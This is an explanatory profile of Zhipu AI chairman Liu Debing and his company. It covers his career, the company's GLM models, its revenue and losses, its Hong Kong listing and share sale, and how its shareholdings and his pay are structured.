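# Liu Debing, chairman of Zhipu AI: his career and the company's growth

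## Liu Debing's training and his work at Tsinghua before 2019

Liu Debing (刘德兵, born 1977) is a Chinese computer engineer and businessman who co-founded Zhipu and is its executive chairman. Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. It grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. According to 财经网's business news item *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), Zhipu was one of the first Chinese companies to concentrate on large models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

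etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong stock-data page, lists the company's legal names as 北京智谱华章科技股份有限公司 in Chinese and Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited in English. The English-language press mostly calls it Zhipu or Zhipu AI, and abroad it uses the brand Z.ai. In June 2026 it announced a plan to rename itself Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to DoNews' *智谱*, a running list of headlines about the company. The name "Knowledge Atlas" fits the company's origins, since the laboratory worked on knowledge graphs before it worked on language models. The second character of 智谱 (Zhipu) is also the last character of 知识图谱, the Chinese term for a knowledge graph.

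Liu's best-known colleague is Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua professor of computer science who led the founding team and is now chief scientist. Zhang Peng (张鹏), the chief executive, earned his degrees at Tsinghua, the last under Tang. Li Juanzi (李涓子), another Tsinghua professor, is a co-founder and non-executive director.

Sources disagree about who founded Zhipu. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Management*, a stock-analysis page, lists these four and Wang Shaolan, a deputy general manager, as co-founders. Caixin Global, the English-language arm of the Chinese business publisher, names only Tang, Zhang and Liu. Altss' *Zhipu AI*, an entry in an investor database, credits Tang, Li and Zhang and lists Liu only as chairman. Only Altss leaves Liu out, and its entry is careless about the other founders too. It first describes them as a team of computer science professors that includes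 Zhang, but later calls Zhang an alumnus.

### The laboratory and its knowledge graph

The laboratory was the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), part of Tsinghua's computer science department. Knowledge engineering is the branch of AI that puts facts into a form a computer can search and reason over. A knowledge graph is one such form: a database that stores facts as entities and the relations between them. Suppose two researchers, Wang and Chen, both at Tsinghua, write a paper together. A knowledge graph holds this as four short statements:

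- the paper → has author → Wang
- the paper → has author → Chen
- Wang → works at → Tsinghua
- Chen → works at → Tsinghua

A program can follow links to find two facts that nobody has entered. It can go from Wang to the paper to Chen to find that Wang and Chen are co-authors, and from the paper to Wang to Tsinghua to find that the paper came from Tsinghua. This is trivial with four statements, but the same procedure applied to millions shows who works with whom, which institutions are strong in a subject, and who might be competent to referee a grant application.

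AMiner, KEG's academic search service, is a graph of this kind built from scholarly records. Each record supplies a title, a list of author names, a journal or conference, a year and some references, which software turns into entities and links. Identifying the researchers is the hard part, because a great many of them can share a name such as "Wang Wei". The system compares co-authors, employers, subjects and dates to work out which papers belong to the same person. A mistake either combines two researchers into one or splits one researcher into two, so users who look up an expert can trust the list of papers only if the matching is correct.

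Tang began a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2002, on data mining and the semantic web (an effort to make the meaning of web pages readable by machines), and joined KEG in 2006. According to 投资界's *49岁，中国教授首富诞生* (2026), he wanted to study social networks, which almost nobody then worked on, and could not find a grant, so he funded the work with the 20,000 yuan he had won for his doctoral thesis. AMiner came out of that work. It has had more than 30 million users since 2006, according to Caixin Global.

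Zhang had also joined the laboratory by then, after finishing a master's degree in 2005. He completed his doctorate only in 2018, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026). He had spent well over a decade around KEG before the company existed.

By January 2019, a few months before Zhipu's founding, AMiner covered more than 200 million papers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese university unveils open platform for AI knowledge computing* (2019). The report describes a new Tsinghua platform that offered AMiner alongside HowNet, a graph of words in Chinese and English, and XLORE, an encyclopedic graph drawn from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. Zhang Bo, who directed the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued at the time that deep learning was limited by its dependence on data and needed large, high-quality stores of knowledge to support it. The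 people around AMiner had spent their careers on this knowledge-based approach. Large language models take nearly the opposite approach, keeping no list of facts and learning instead from patterns in their training text.

### Liu's degrees and first job

*智谱董事长刘德兵年薪1.57亿近营收五分之一 而公司一年亏了46.98亿* (齐, 2026), an article mainly about Liu's pay, gives the fullest account of his early career. Liu received a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Beijing Jiaotong University in July 1999. In July 2007 he received a doctorate in the same subject from the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. Caixin Global also reports that he earned his doctorate at the Academy.

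齐宏莹 (Qi Hongying), an intern reporter at the telecoms business site 运营商财经网, gives no source for the biography. Where her article can be compared with others, it mostly agrees with them. Its pay figures for Liu and Zhang match those of Simply Wall St, though it miscounts the months since the listing. It also dates degrees to the month, as directors' biographies published by Hong Kong-listed companies typically do. Qi took the pay figures from Knowledge Atlas Technology's 2025 annual report, which has a chapter on directors and senior management. The dates probably come from the company itself, but this is an inference.

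"Computer science and technology" is the name of an entire discipline in the Chinese degree system, so it does not show whether Liu's doctoral work was on databases, networks, graphics or something else. 齐 names neither a thesis nor a supervisor. The article also does not account for the eight years between the two degrees, which is enough time for a master's degree followed by a doctorate, or for a few years of work before graduate school.

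After his doctorate, Liu became a research engineer at the Beijing institute of 特艺（中国）科技有限公司, apparently the Chinese subsidiary of Technicolor, the French film and video technology group, for which 特艺 is a Chinese name. 齐 does not date or describe the job. Liu must have held it between July 2007 and 2013, when he arrived at Tsinghua according to Caixin Global. If he held no other post in those years, he spent nearly as long in corporate research as he later spent at the university before Zhipu was founded.

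### A senior engineer at Tsinghua

Liu joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer (高级工程师). 齐 and Caixin Global both give this title, but only Caixin Global gives the year. The post is neither junior nor a kind of professorship, though it is easy to mistake for either.

Chinese institutions promote teaching and engineering staff on separate career tracks. A lecturer becomes an associate professor and then a professor. An engineer becomes a senior engineer, which generally ranks with associate professor, and the one grade above that ranks with full professor. Professors teach, publish, supervise doctoral students and usually run their own research groups, whereas senior engineers tend to build and look after systems, facilities and projects.

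Senior engineer is a professional qualification that someone can hold in almost any technical job, in companies as well as in universities and research institutes. Bingfeng Liu, who has a master's degree, is a senior engineer at SIAT, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. He directs a division for research on rodents, where he manages daily operations and standardises laboratory-animal techniques (SIAT, *Bingfeng LIU*, 2026). Liang Jia'en, co-founder and chairman of the speech-recognition company Unisound, qualified as a senior engineer in October 2024, long after he left academic research.

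Liu Debing's title shows his rank and the kind of post he held, but not what his daily work was. It also contradicts Altss's account, which more or less presents Zhipu as a company started entirely by professors.

Neither of Liu's two recorded degrees is from Tsinghua, though some press accounts call him an alumnus. He could have taken an unrecorded master's degree there in the gap before 2007, but nothing points to one. 财新网's *智谱三杰* (2026; roughly "The three heroes of Zhipu") groups Tang, Zhang and Liu as a 清华系团队, a "Tsinghua-lineage team", which a reader could easily take to mean that all three studied there. In Chinese business writing, however, 系 covers anyone who came up through an institution, including employees, and Liu belongs to the "Tsinghua lineage" because he worked there. Tang's first degree, in automation, was from Yanshan University.

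Liu has also held a management post at the university, though sources conflict on whether he still does. Altss lists him as current deputy director of Tsinghua's "Big Data Research Center", while 齐 describes him as a former deputy director of the Science and Technology Big Data Research Center (科技大数据研究中心), a unit of the university's Institute for Data Science. These are almost certainly the same job. 齐's account is more reliable because it gives the unit's full name and was published in November 2026. The Altss entry is undated, mentions no year later than 2024, and omits the Hong Kong listing.

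The present tense may still have been correct when the description was first written. If so, Liu kept his university appointment for some years after 2019, much as Tang did. Neither source dates the start or end of the appointment. 齐 mentions it before discussing the founding of Zhipu, which suggests but does not prove that it began before 2019.

The claim that Liu was part of KEG is based only on the Caixin Global profile, which reports that the three men met there. 齐 does not mention the laboratory and puts Liu's management post in the Institute for Data Science, which is separate from the computer science department. The two accounts could both be true, since staff at a large university often work across units.

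None of the accounts of Liu's career mentions a role in AMiner. He cannot have been one of its first builders at Tsinghua, because he was still a doctoral student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when KEG launched it in 2006, and he didn't join the university until 2013. It is quite plausible that he helped run or extend it after that, since senior engineers do that sort of work and his research centre covered a similar subject. 投资界 describes AMiner as a system for mining big data on science and technology, which is nearly the centre's name, but this resemblance is only circumstantial evidence that he was involved.

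Liu's research before 2019, and how much of it went into the technology Zhipu started with, cannot be established. His biographies list no publications or patents, which might have shown what he worked on. Searching for them by name is unreliable because a paper signed "Liu Debing" could be by any number of people, the same problem AMiner's designers faced. Without a thesis title, a list of co-authors or firm dates for his jobs, there is little to match a paper against.

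## Zhipu from its founding in 2019 to a business selling language models

Zhipu was founded on 11 June 2019, according to Chang and Li at the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES Asia. Sources disagree about who founded it, mostly over whether to include Liu and Li Juanzi. Caixin Global lists Liu as a founder but not Li Juanzi. Caproasia's *China Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI Raised $140 Million in Latest Funding*, a July 2025 item for investors, credits only the two professors, Tang and Li Juanzi, and describes Liu as chairman and a key controlling shareholder.

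Neither account cites a registration record, which would show who put up the first money. Caixin's list comes from a profile of the men who run the company, which draws partly on insiders, and Li has no executive job there. Caproasia's is a phrase in a long headline about a funding round, and it reads like the usual practice of crediting professors for a university spin-off. It seems fairly likely that Liu was a founder, because by 2025 he and Tang effectively controlled the company, which would be odd for a chairman hired from outside.

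Caixin also reports that Tang handles technology, Zhang handles commercialisation and Liu handles "capital operations". In Chinese business usage, the last term usually covers raising money, arranging shareholdings and preparing a listing. These descriptions come from an AI-generated Caixin digest, which gives no example of a deal that Liu handled.

KEG continued at Tsinghua alongside the new company. In *GLM*, a set of slides from 2024, Tang thanks Zhipu and three Tsinghua laboratories, including KEG, for technical work on the models. He also lists a home-built knowledge graph, the old speciality, as one of several sources of data behind the company's products. It has about a hundred million entries. It is unclear on what terms the university let the company use its research.

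Zhipu's first products are also poorly recorded. They were most likely data services and knowledge graphs like AMiner's, since the founding team knew how to build those. They are very unlikely to have been large language models, because TechNode (2025) dates the company's research on those to 2020. Zhipu opened its cloud platform for models in 2021, but for years it earned most of its money from on-premises deployment, installing models on customers' own computers.

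### How GLM learned from blanks

GLM, short for General Language Model, was first the name of a training method that Zhengxiao Du and six colleagues, including Tang, published in 2021. The method removes parts of a text and trains the model to fill them in.

1. The training program cuts out some stretches of text at random, say "to Tianjin" and "platform four", and leaves one blank for each: "The train ___ leaves at nine from ___." A blank can hide any number of words, so the model cannot tell how many are missing.
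2. The model reads the whole damaged sentence, including the words that come after each blank.
3. It fills the blanks in random order, one word at a time. Suppose it starts with the second. It assigns a probability to every word it knows, and the program notes the probability of the right one, "platform". With "platform" in place the model predicts "four", and then a marker that ends the blank.
4. It fills the first blank in the same way, with "platform four" now in view.
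5. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the right words more probable next time.

If D is the damaged sentence, the program tries to increase

log P(platform | D) + log P(four | D, platform) + log P(end | D, platform, four) + …

with similar terms for the other blank. Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the procedure is the same.

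The method combines two older ones. BERT, a Google model from 2018, also filled blanks and read in both directions, which suits tasks such as classifying a text, but it could not write at length. OpenAI's GPT models write well because they predict each next word from the words before it, but they never see what comes after. GLM reads in both directions and writes in one. When the blank covers the whole end of a text, its task becomes the same as GPT's. Tang rates the approaches as follows, with T5, another Google model, as the fourth:

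| Method | Understanding a text | Writing from a given text | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | good | not directly | not directly |
| GPT | possible | possible | good |
| T5 | possible | good | possible |
| GLM | good | good | good |

GLM compares best in the table, and there was a case for using it in models of modest size. But OpenAI kept the simpler method and made its GPT models much larger, and they became good at what the other two columns cover as well.

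### Three decisions about what to build

OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. According to Caixin's profile, Zhipu then committed fully to large models, the first of three turning points. It joined Wudao 2.0, a project of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Training at that size cost too much and took too long, so Zhipu went back to smaller GLM models. Tang's timeline dates GLM-10B, with 10 billion parameters, to December 2021.

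In late 2021 Zhipu decided to return to models above 100 billion parameters, because they performed better on tasks outside their training. The result was GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model released in August 2022. Tang illustrates the difference with a problem about the cost of five *jin* of watermelon at 10 yuan per *jin* (half a kilogram). GLM-10B answered 30 yuan, while GLM-130B wrote out 5 × 10 and answered 50.

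It is less clear how Zhipu paid for the computing. Caixin reports that it saved money by buying used graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) from game developers. Tang says a supercomputing centre in Jinan provided the computing power to train GLM-130B. Both accounts can be true if Zhipu used the second-hand chips for other work, such as experiments or running the finished model. Tang notes that GLM-130B could run on four RTX 3090 gaming cards.

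GLM-130B was the only Asian model in a Stanford comparison of leading systems, where it matched GPT-3 on accuracy and came first on robustness. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Tang concedes on one slide that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed Chinese research to be a generation behind. Below that, he lists OpenAI's products beside Zhipu's counterparts, including ChatGLM for ChatGPT, CogView for the image generator DALL·E, and CodeGeeX for the programming model Codex. Zhipu released ChatGLM in March 2023, and its small version, ChatGLM-6B, could run on a single GPU.

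In 2024 Zhipu had models for text, images, video and code, and it soon added software that operated a phone. This range is hard to reconcile with the board's later claim that the company did not divert resources into multiple product lines when the industry was hot. The claim appears in the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which Zhipu filed under its new English name, Z.AI Co., Ltd.

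Zhipu's third decision narrowed its focus by putting coding tools that carry out tasks ahead of simple conversation. Caixin attributes the decision to internal discussions and gives no date. The board reasons that programming provides unusually clear feedback. Code runs or fails, and its tests pass or fail, so a training program can reward a model for success without a person judging each answer. Skills that a model learns this way, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors, should carry over to other long tasks.

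Zhipu launched a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, in 2025. It released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 with 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in GLM-4.5, according to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. GLM-5 uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token, which lowers the cost of running it. In late June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena's list for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

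Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, describes GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. But according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, an earlier Zhipu model was tied for first place on Code Arena in late 2025. These claims are hard to reconcile, though the writers may be referring to different lists or may disagree about which benchmarks are major.

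Caixin does not credit Liu, or any other individual, with any of the three decisions. His name is also absent from the research that came out of the first two. Tang's slides end with a list of ten papers, including those on GLM, GLM-130B and CodeGeeX. Tang is an author of all ten, Zhang and Li Juanzi of two each, and Liu of none. The list stops in 2023, so it does not show whether Liu signed the team reports on later models such as GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. A chairman's name among dozens of others on one of those reports would be weak evidence of technical work.

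### Revenue, costs and losses

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, and research spending grew even faster until 2024. The last column shows research spending divided by revenue.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research spending (million yuan) | Research spending per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.47 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.25 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.03 |
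| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4.39 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 2,131.2 | 2.23 |

In 2022 Zhipu was a small software firm with a large research budget. In 2024 it spent seven yuan on research for every yuan of revenue, and investors covered the difference. By July 2025 the company had raised about $1.5 billion, according to Caproasia, from backers that included Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and a venture fund of the oil company Saudi Aramco. Caixin describes fundraising as Liu's responsibility, though none of the sources used here connects him with a particular round.

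Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* puts the loss for 2025 at 4.72 billion yuan, against 2.96 billion the year before. Qi Hongying's article on Liu's pay gives 4.698 billion, probably because that figure covers only the part belonging to the company's own shareholders. The company also reports an "adjusted" loss, which excludes certain items it considers separate from its day-to-day business and which came to 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, almost exactly the research budget.

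On-premises work still supplied 73.7% of revenue in 2025, or 534.0 million yuan. The other 26.3%, 190.4 million yuan, came from the cloud service, where customers send text to a model on Zhipu's computers and usually pay by the token. Each on-premises sale is a project in which Zhipu installs the model, the customer accepts it, and the company books the revenue once. Zhipu earns cloud revenue as customers use the service, and every request uses its computing time. In 2025 the company kept 48.8% of on-premises revenue after direct costs, but only 18.9% of cloud revenue.

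Six months later the proportions had flipped. Cloud services brought in 825.2 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 86.5% of the total, and on-premises work shrank to 13.5%. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) led with the comparison to the first half of 2025, when Zhipu's revenue was 190.9 million yuan. Compared with the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first half from the full year, total revenue rose by about 79%, cloud revenue grew fivefold and on-premises revenue fell by about 65%.

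The board says Zhipu deliberately cut back on licensing software for customers' own machines and became choosier about on-premises projects. Weak demand would produce the same figures, and timing could explain part of them, since large institutions often sign off projects late in the year. The business that made Zhipu's early money is now a minor part of the company.

Programmers account for much of the cloud growth. The Coding Plan had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of the 2025 results, and Zhipu raised its price by 30% in February 2026. Zhipu also raised cloud prices, and by late August the average price was about double its January level, while the volume of tokens had grown more than fortyfold. The accounts show a far smaller rise in sales than the eightyfold increase these two figures imply. The volume figure runs two months past the end of the half-year, and it probably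 includes many cheap or free tokens.

Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025 and about 26% in the first half of 2026, as the company did far more cloud work. The cloud margin has improved to 24.6%, but cloud work is still less profitable than the rest of the business. Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in the half-year, 12.1% less than a year earlier, and the board describes the loss as narrowing. The adjusted loss rose 12.1% to 1.96 billion yuan, though Zhipu now loses much less for each yuan of revenue.

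### The US Entity List and Chinese chips

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, saying their AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed companies with American goods or technology, and the department rarely grants one. This restriction covers Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, including those manufactured outside the United States. The listing does not stop Americans from using Zhipu's models, and anyone can download GLM-5 and run it under a permissive licence.

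Zhipu had begun to prepare for Chinese hardware before the designation. Tang's 2024 slides list Huawei's Ascend 910 and processors from Hygon and Sunway among the chips that could run GLM-130B. The United States had restricted sales of top AI chips to all of China since October 2022, so even unlisted Chinese developers had reason to look for alternatives, and the designation made Zhipu's search more urgent.

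Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site, treats the use of Chinese hardware under US sanctions as an achievement in itself, separate from the GLM-5 model's quality. But running a model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them, and most of what Zhipu has published about its progress concerns running models.

In the 2025 results, the board described GLM models as about as efficient on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. In the interim results, Zhipu gave more detail and made a slightly more modest claim. It now runs models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and its cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of 2026. But it has served very heavy traffic entirely from Chinese hardware only with GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap model it released in August 2026. The chips' main weakness is memory. A model has to keep a record of the text it is working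 on, and with very long inputs that record becomes too large for the chips to hold or move quickly.

Zhipu's engineers rewrote the software that runs GLM-5.3 so that it moved less data by doing more calculation, and they used the model itself to help write and tune the code. The announcement gives the resulting speed of service on the same chips as three times as fast in one passage and 300% faster, which would be four times as fast, in another. The board now puts the cost of coding work on these chips on a par with mainstream imported GPUs.

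Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash in public under a false name, Ox-Alpha. Within a week it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It sells for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. The larger GLM-5.3, also from August, has the same design and size as GLM-5.2. Zhipu changed only the last stage of training, in which the model practises long tasks and is rewarded for success, and the share of real coding jobs it finished rose by more than half.

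Zhipu released GLM-5.4, the newest model in the series, to Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that it accepts images and can take in a million tokens at once. Image input is the main addition, since GLM-5.2 could already handle inputs of that length. A member of Zhipu's operations team said that the company had spent three months enlarging both the model and its "Loop Transformer", a design that sends text through the same layers of the network several times to do more calculation without many more parameters. In August the board had described that design as an idea that had passed early experiments. Zhipu put GLM-5.4 on sale before it published the model's size or any test results.

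## The chairman's post, the shareholdings and the Hong Kong listing

Liu was chairman before Zhipu went public. He signed a filing by Knowledge Atlas Technology on 19 December 2025 as executive director and chairman of the board. The date he took the post is less clear. A May 2026 analysis by Simply Wall St lists him as executive chairman for 1.2 years, which suggests he started around March 2025. It lists the same 1.2 years on the board for four other directors, including Zhang Peng, whose start it dates to 26 March 2025.

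Five people rarely join a board together unless the company is forming a new one. Start-ups in China usually begin as limited liability companies and have to become joint stock companies, with newly elected boards, before they can list. Zhipu signed up a bank to prepare its listing five days after Zhang's start date, so March 2025 is more likely to be when Liu was elected to the converted company's board than when he was first appointed. Altss' entry, which seems to date from about 2024, already calls him chairman. The date of his first appointment is unknown.

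### The chairman, the chief executive and the board

A chairman leads the board, calls its meetings, sets its agenda and makes sure directors have the information they need to supervise the managers. An executive chairman also has a management job in the company. Zhang is chief executive and general manager, so he runs daily operations and answers to the board that Liu leads. It is less clear how the two men divide the work in practice. Caixin Global's phrase "capital operations" is still the only description of Liu's management job.

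Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026) lists nine directors in March 2026:

| Role | Directors |
|---|---|
| Executive | Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Zhang Xiaohan |
| Non-executive | Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing, Wang Meng |
| Independent non-executive | Yang Qiang, Xie Deren, Tang Ying |

Tang Jie, the chief scientist, is not a director. By 9 July Xu Wenming had replaced Tang Ying on the board, probably at the annual general meeting on 22 June, and the other eight directors were the same. Liu signed the 9 July announcement as chairman, and Qi Hongying also called him chairman in a November 2026 article on his pay. He very probably still holds the post in December.

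### From tutoring to trading

Zhipu first prepared to list in mainland China. According to Chang and Li, in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, it reached an agreement with the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC) on 31 March 2025. Lv (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*, reported in mid-April that the company had registered with the Beijing securities regulator. In pre-listing "tutoring", a bank teaches a company's directors and main shareholders their legal duties and helps it fix weaknesses in its accounts and governance. Mainland exchanges require this step, unlike Hong Kong's.

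Zhipu nevertheless listed in Hong Kong first, under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which admits specialist technology companies that cannot meet the usual tests of profit, revenue or cash flow. It passed the exchange's listing committee hearing in December, according to Zhitong Finance's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025).

On 30 December Zhipu set its offering at 37.42 million new shares, priced at HK$116.20 each. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives the company's value at that price as HK$51.8 billion. That figure is correct only if it includes the extra shares the banks had an option to sell. The banks used the option in full on 4 February, which added 5.62 million shares and brought the total raised to about HK$5 billion before costs.

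Trading began on 8 January 2026, as HKEX announced in its *Trading Arrangement Notices*. A press release from Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has a base, put Zhipu's market value that day at more than HK$52.8 billion (*數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億*, 2026). That is about HK$120 a share, barely above the offer price.

### The trillion-dollar peak and the July share sale

The shares rose sharply over the next five months, reaching HK$2,094 on 18 June, up 26% in a day, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*. On 22 June they touched HK$2,980. 财新网 reports that this made Zhipu the first Chinese large-model company worth more than a trillion. The market values in the table are each price multiplied by the number of shares in issue at the time.

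| Date in 2026 | Price per share (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (offer price) | 116.20 | 51 |
| 18 June | 2,094 | 934 |
| 22 June (highest price) | 2,980 | 1,329 |
| 8 July (close) | 1,825 | 814 |

These values are partly notional. Only about half of Zhipu's shares trade in Hong Kong, and the rest, including most of those attributed to Liu, are unlisted. The HK$2,980 share price came from trading in the listed half alone, and nobody could have sold the whole company at close to that price.

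The high share price made it cheap for Zhipu to raise money, which it needed. By the end of June it had spent more than 93% of the HK$4.9 billion it raised from the listing after costs. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, linked the opportunity to raise money to the rally and to the gap Anthropic left when it shut down its Fable 5 model. On 24 June the Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Bloomberg, said a sale could follow once a six-month ban on selling shares ended on 8 July.

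Zhipu announced the sale the next morning. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) sets out the terms. In a placing, a company sells new shares directly to selected investors, usually at a discount. CICC was to find at least six buyers for up to 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588, 13% below the previous day's close. Shareholders did not have to approve the deal, because on 22 June they had given the board a general mandate to issue up to 20% more shares.

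The placing closed on 13 July and brought in HK$31.375 billion after costs, according to Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). Zhipu raised more than six times as much as in its original listing while selling fewer than half as many shares. The new shares make up 4.25% of the enlarged company. Zhipu expects to spend all the money on research, computing power, expansion and acquisitions by the end of 2027.

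The deal clearly falls under "capital operations". But Liu's signature on the announcement is weak evidence that he arranged it, because chairmen routinely sign such documents.

Zhipu also wants to list in Shanghai. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports a plan to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Atlas announces annual general meeting* (2026) puts the offering at 9.1 million to 38.8 million new shares, or 2% to 8% of the enlarged company. At the July placing price, about 10.7 million shares would raise the 15 billion yuan. According to 财经网, the regulator's tutoring process had reached its acceptance stage, the last check before a company can apply to the exchange.

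### Who controls the shares

etnet attributes 20.82% of Zhipu to Liu, based on a disclosure dated 8 January 2026. Simply Wall St gives his own holding as 0.21%. If the company is worth HK$1 trillion, the first stake is worth about HK$208 billion and the second HK$2.1 billion.

The larger figure is a deemed interest. Disclosure rules attribute shares to a person who controls them or acts jointly with their holders, whether or not that person owns them. Much of the difference comes from shares held by limited partnerships. The general partner runs the partnership and normally decides how to vote its shares, even a very large block, though its own financial stake may be tiny and the limited partners may own nearly all of the value.

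On 5 April 2023, Liu, Tang, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng, Xu Bin and three partnerships signed a concert party agreement, under which they vote together for as long as they hold shares. The partnerships are Beijing Lianpai Technology Development Center and two registered in Zhuhai, Huihui and Zhideng. The Zhuhai partnerships appear to hold the employee share scheme's shares, because the group's total adds up only if those shares are included.

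The next table combines figures from Knowledge Atlas Technology's placing announcement and Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*. Xu's holding is the remainder after subtracting the others. The percentages are from just before the July placing.

| Holder | Shares (million) | Share of company | Value at HK$1 trillion (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee share scheme | 66.68 | 14.96% | 149.6 |
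| Beijing Lianpai | 34.04 | 7.63% | 76.3 |
| Tang Jie | 26.84 | 6.02% | 60.2 |
| Li Juanzi | 3.4 | 0.76% | 7.6 |
| Liu Debing | 0.9 | 0.21% | 2.1 |
| Xu Bin | 0.8 | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| Zhang Peng | 0.4 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| Whole group | 133.04 | 29.84% | 298.4 |

The 20.82% can be traced to particular rows:

1. The employee scheme and Lianpai together hold 100,717,430 shares.
2. The January disclosure attributes 91,640,723 unlisted shares to Liu. The group also has 10,001,857 listed shares, which makes 101,642,580.
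3. The difference is 925,150 shares, or 0.21% of the company, which is Liu's own holding.

The match is so close that it is probably not a coincidence. It means the disclosure attributes to Liu his own shares and the partnerships' shares, except those now listed. He presumably controls the partnerships as general partner or through a company that holds that role. The 20.82% excludes Tang's shares, which are linked to Liu's only by the voting agreement.

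Although Tang owns about 29 times as many shares as Liu in his own name, Liu appears to control about three-quarters of the group's votes, which would give him the advantage if the two disagreed in a formal vote. But the company's summary of the agreement includes no rule for settling disagreements, and Tang's standing as leader of the founding team may matter more than Liu's share of the votes.

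The group held 33.03% of the votes before the listing and 29.84% after the banks used their option. This put it below the 30% at which Hong Kong's rules define a shareholder as controlling, and the company now calls it the "single largest group of shareholders". Its percentage fell because Zhipu issued new shares. The group held almost exactly the same number of shares in July as before the listing, so the founders had apparently not sold shares during the rally.

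After the placing, the group's stake was down to 28.6%. Major decisions at a Chinese joint stock company need two-thirds of the votes cast, so the group can still block one on its own when shareholders cast less than about 86% of all votes.

### Liu's wealth

In July, CNN Indonesia's *Liu Debing, Bos AI China Pesaing OpenAI yang Berharta Rp470 T* (2026) put Liu's fortune at 470 trillion rupiah. At 17,000 rupiah to the US dollar, that is about US$28 billion, or HK$216 billion, but Liu's own shares were worth about HK$1.7 billion at the closing price on 8 July.

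The estimate is close to HK$213 billion, which is what all the shares linked to Liu, including the partnerships' shares, were worth at the 18 June price. Whoever calculated it probably counted the partnerships' shares as his own. Most of those shares belong to the employee scheme, which exists to reward staff.

Liu's own 0.21% stake probably understates his wealth, since he may also own part of what the partnerships hold. If 11% of their shares were his, he would have been worth about HK$22 billion at the July price, a tenth of the press estimate. Tang's fortune is easier to judge because his shares are in his own name. They were worth about HK$49 billion on the same day.

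### Pay of 157 million yuan

Liu's reported pay for 2025 was 157.14 million yuan, more than twice Zhang's 68.43 million. Hong Kong companies have to break down each director's pay in their accounts, but neither Simply Wall St nor Qi repeats the breakdown for Liu, so the amount he received in share awards has to be inferred.

Almost all of Liu's pay probably came from bonuses, shares or options rather than salary. Salary made up only 3.4% of Zhang Peng's pay, about 2.3 million yuan, and the rest was bonuses, which Simply Wall St defines to include shares and options. Zhang Peng had received about 3 million yuan in total the year before. Zhang Xiaohan, the third executive director, received 2.61 million in 2025. If Liu's salary was close to these amounts, more than 150 million yuan of his pay was not salary. Zhipu's spending on share awards for all staff also rose, from 4.2 million yuan in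 the first half of 2024 to 158.9 million in the first half of 2025.

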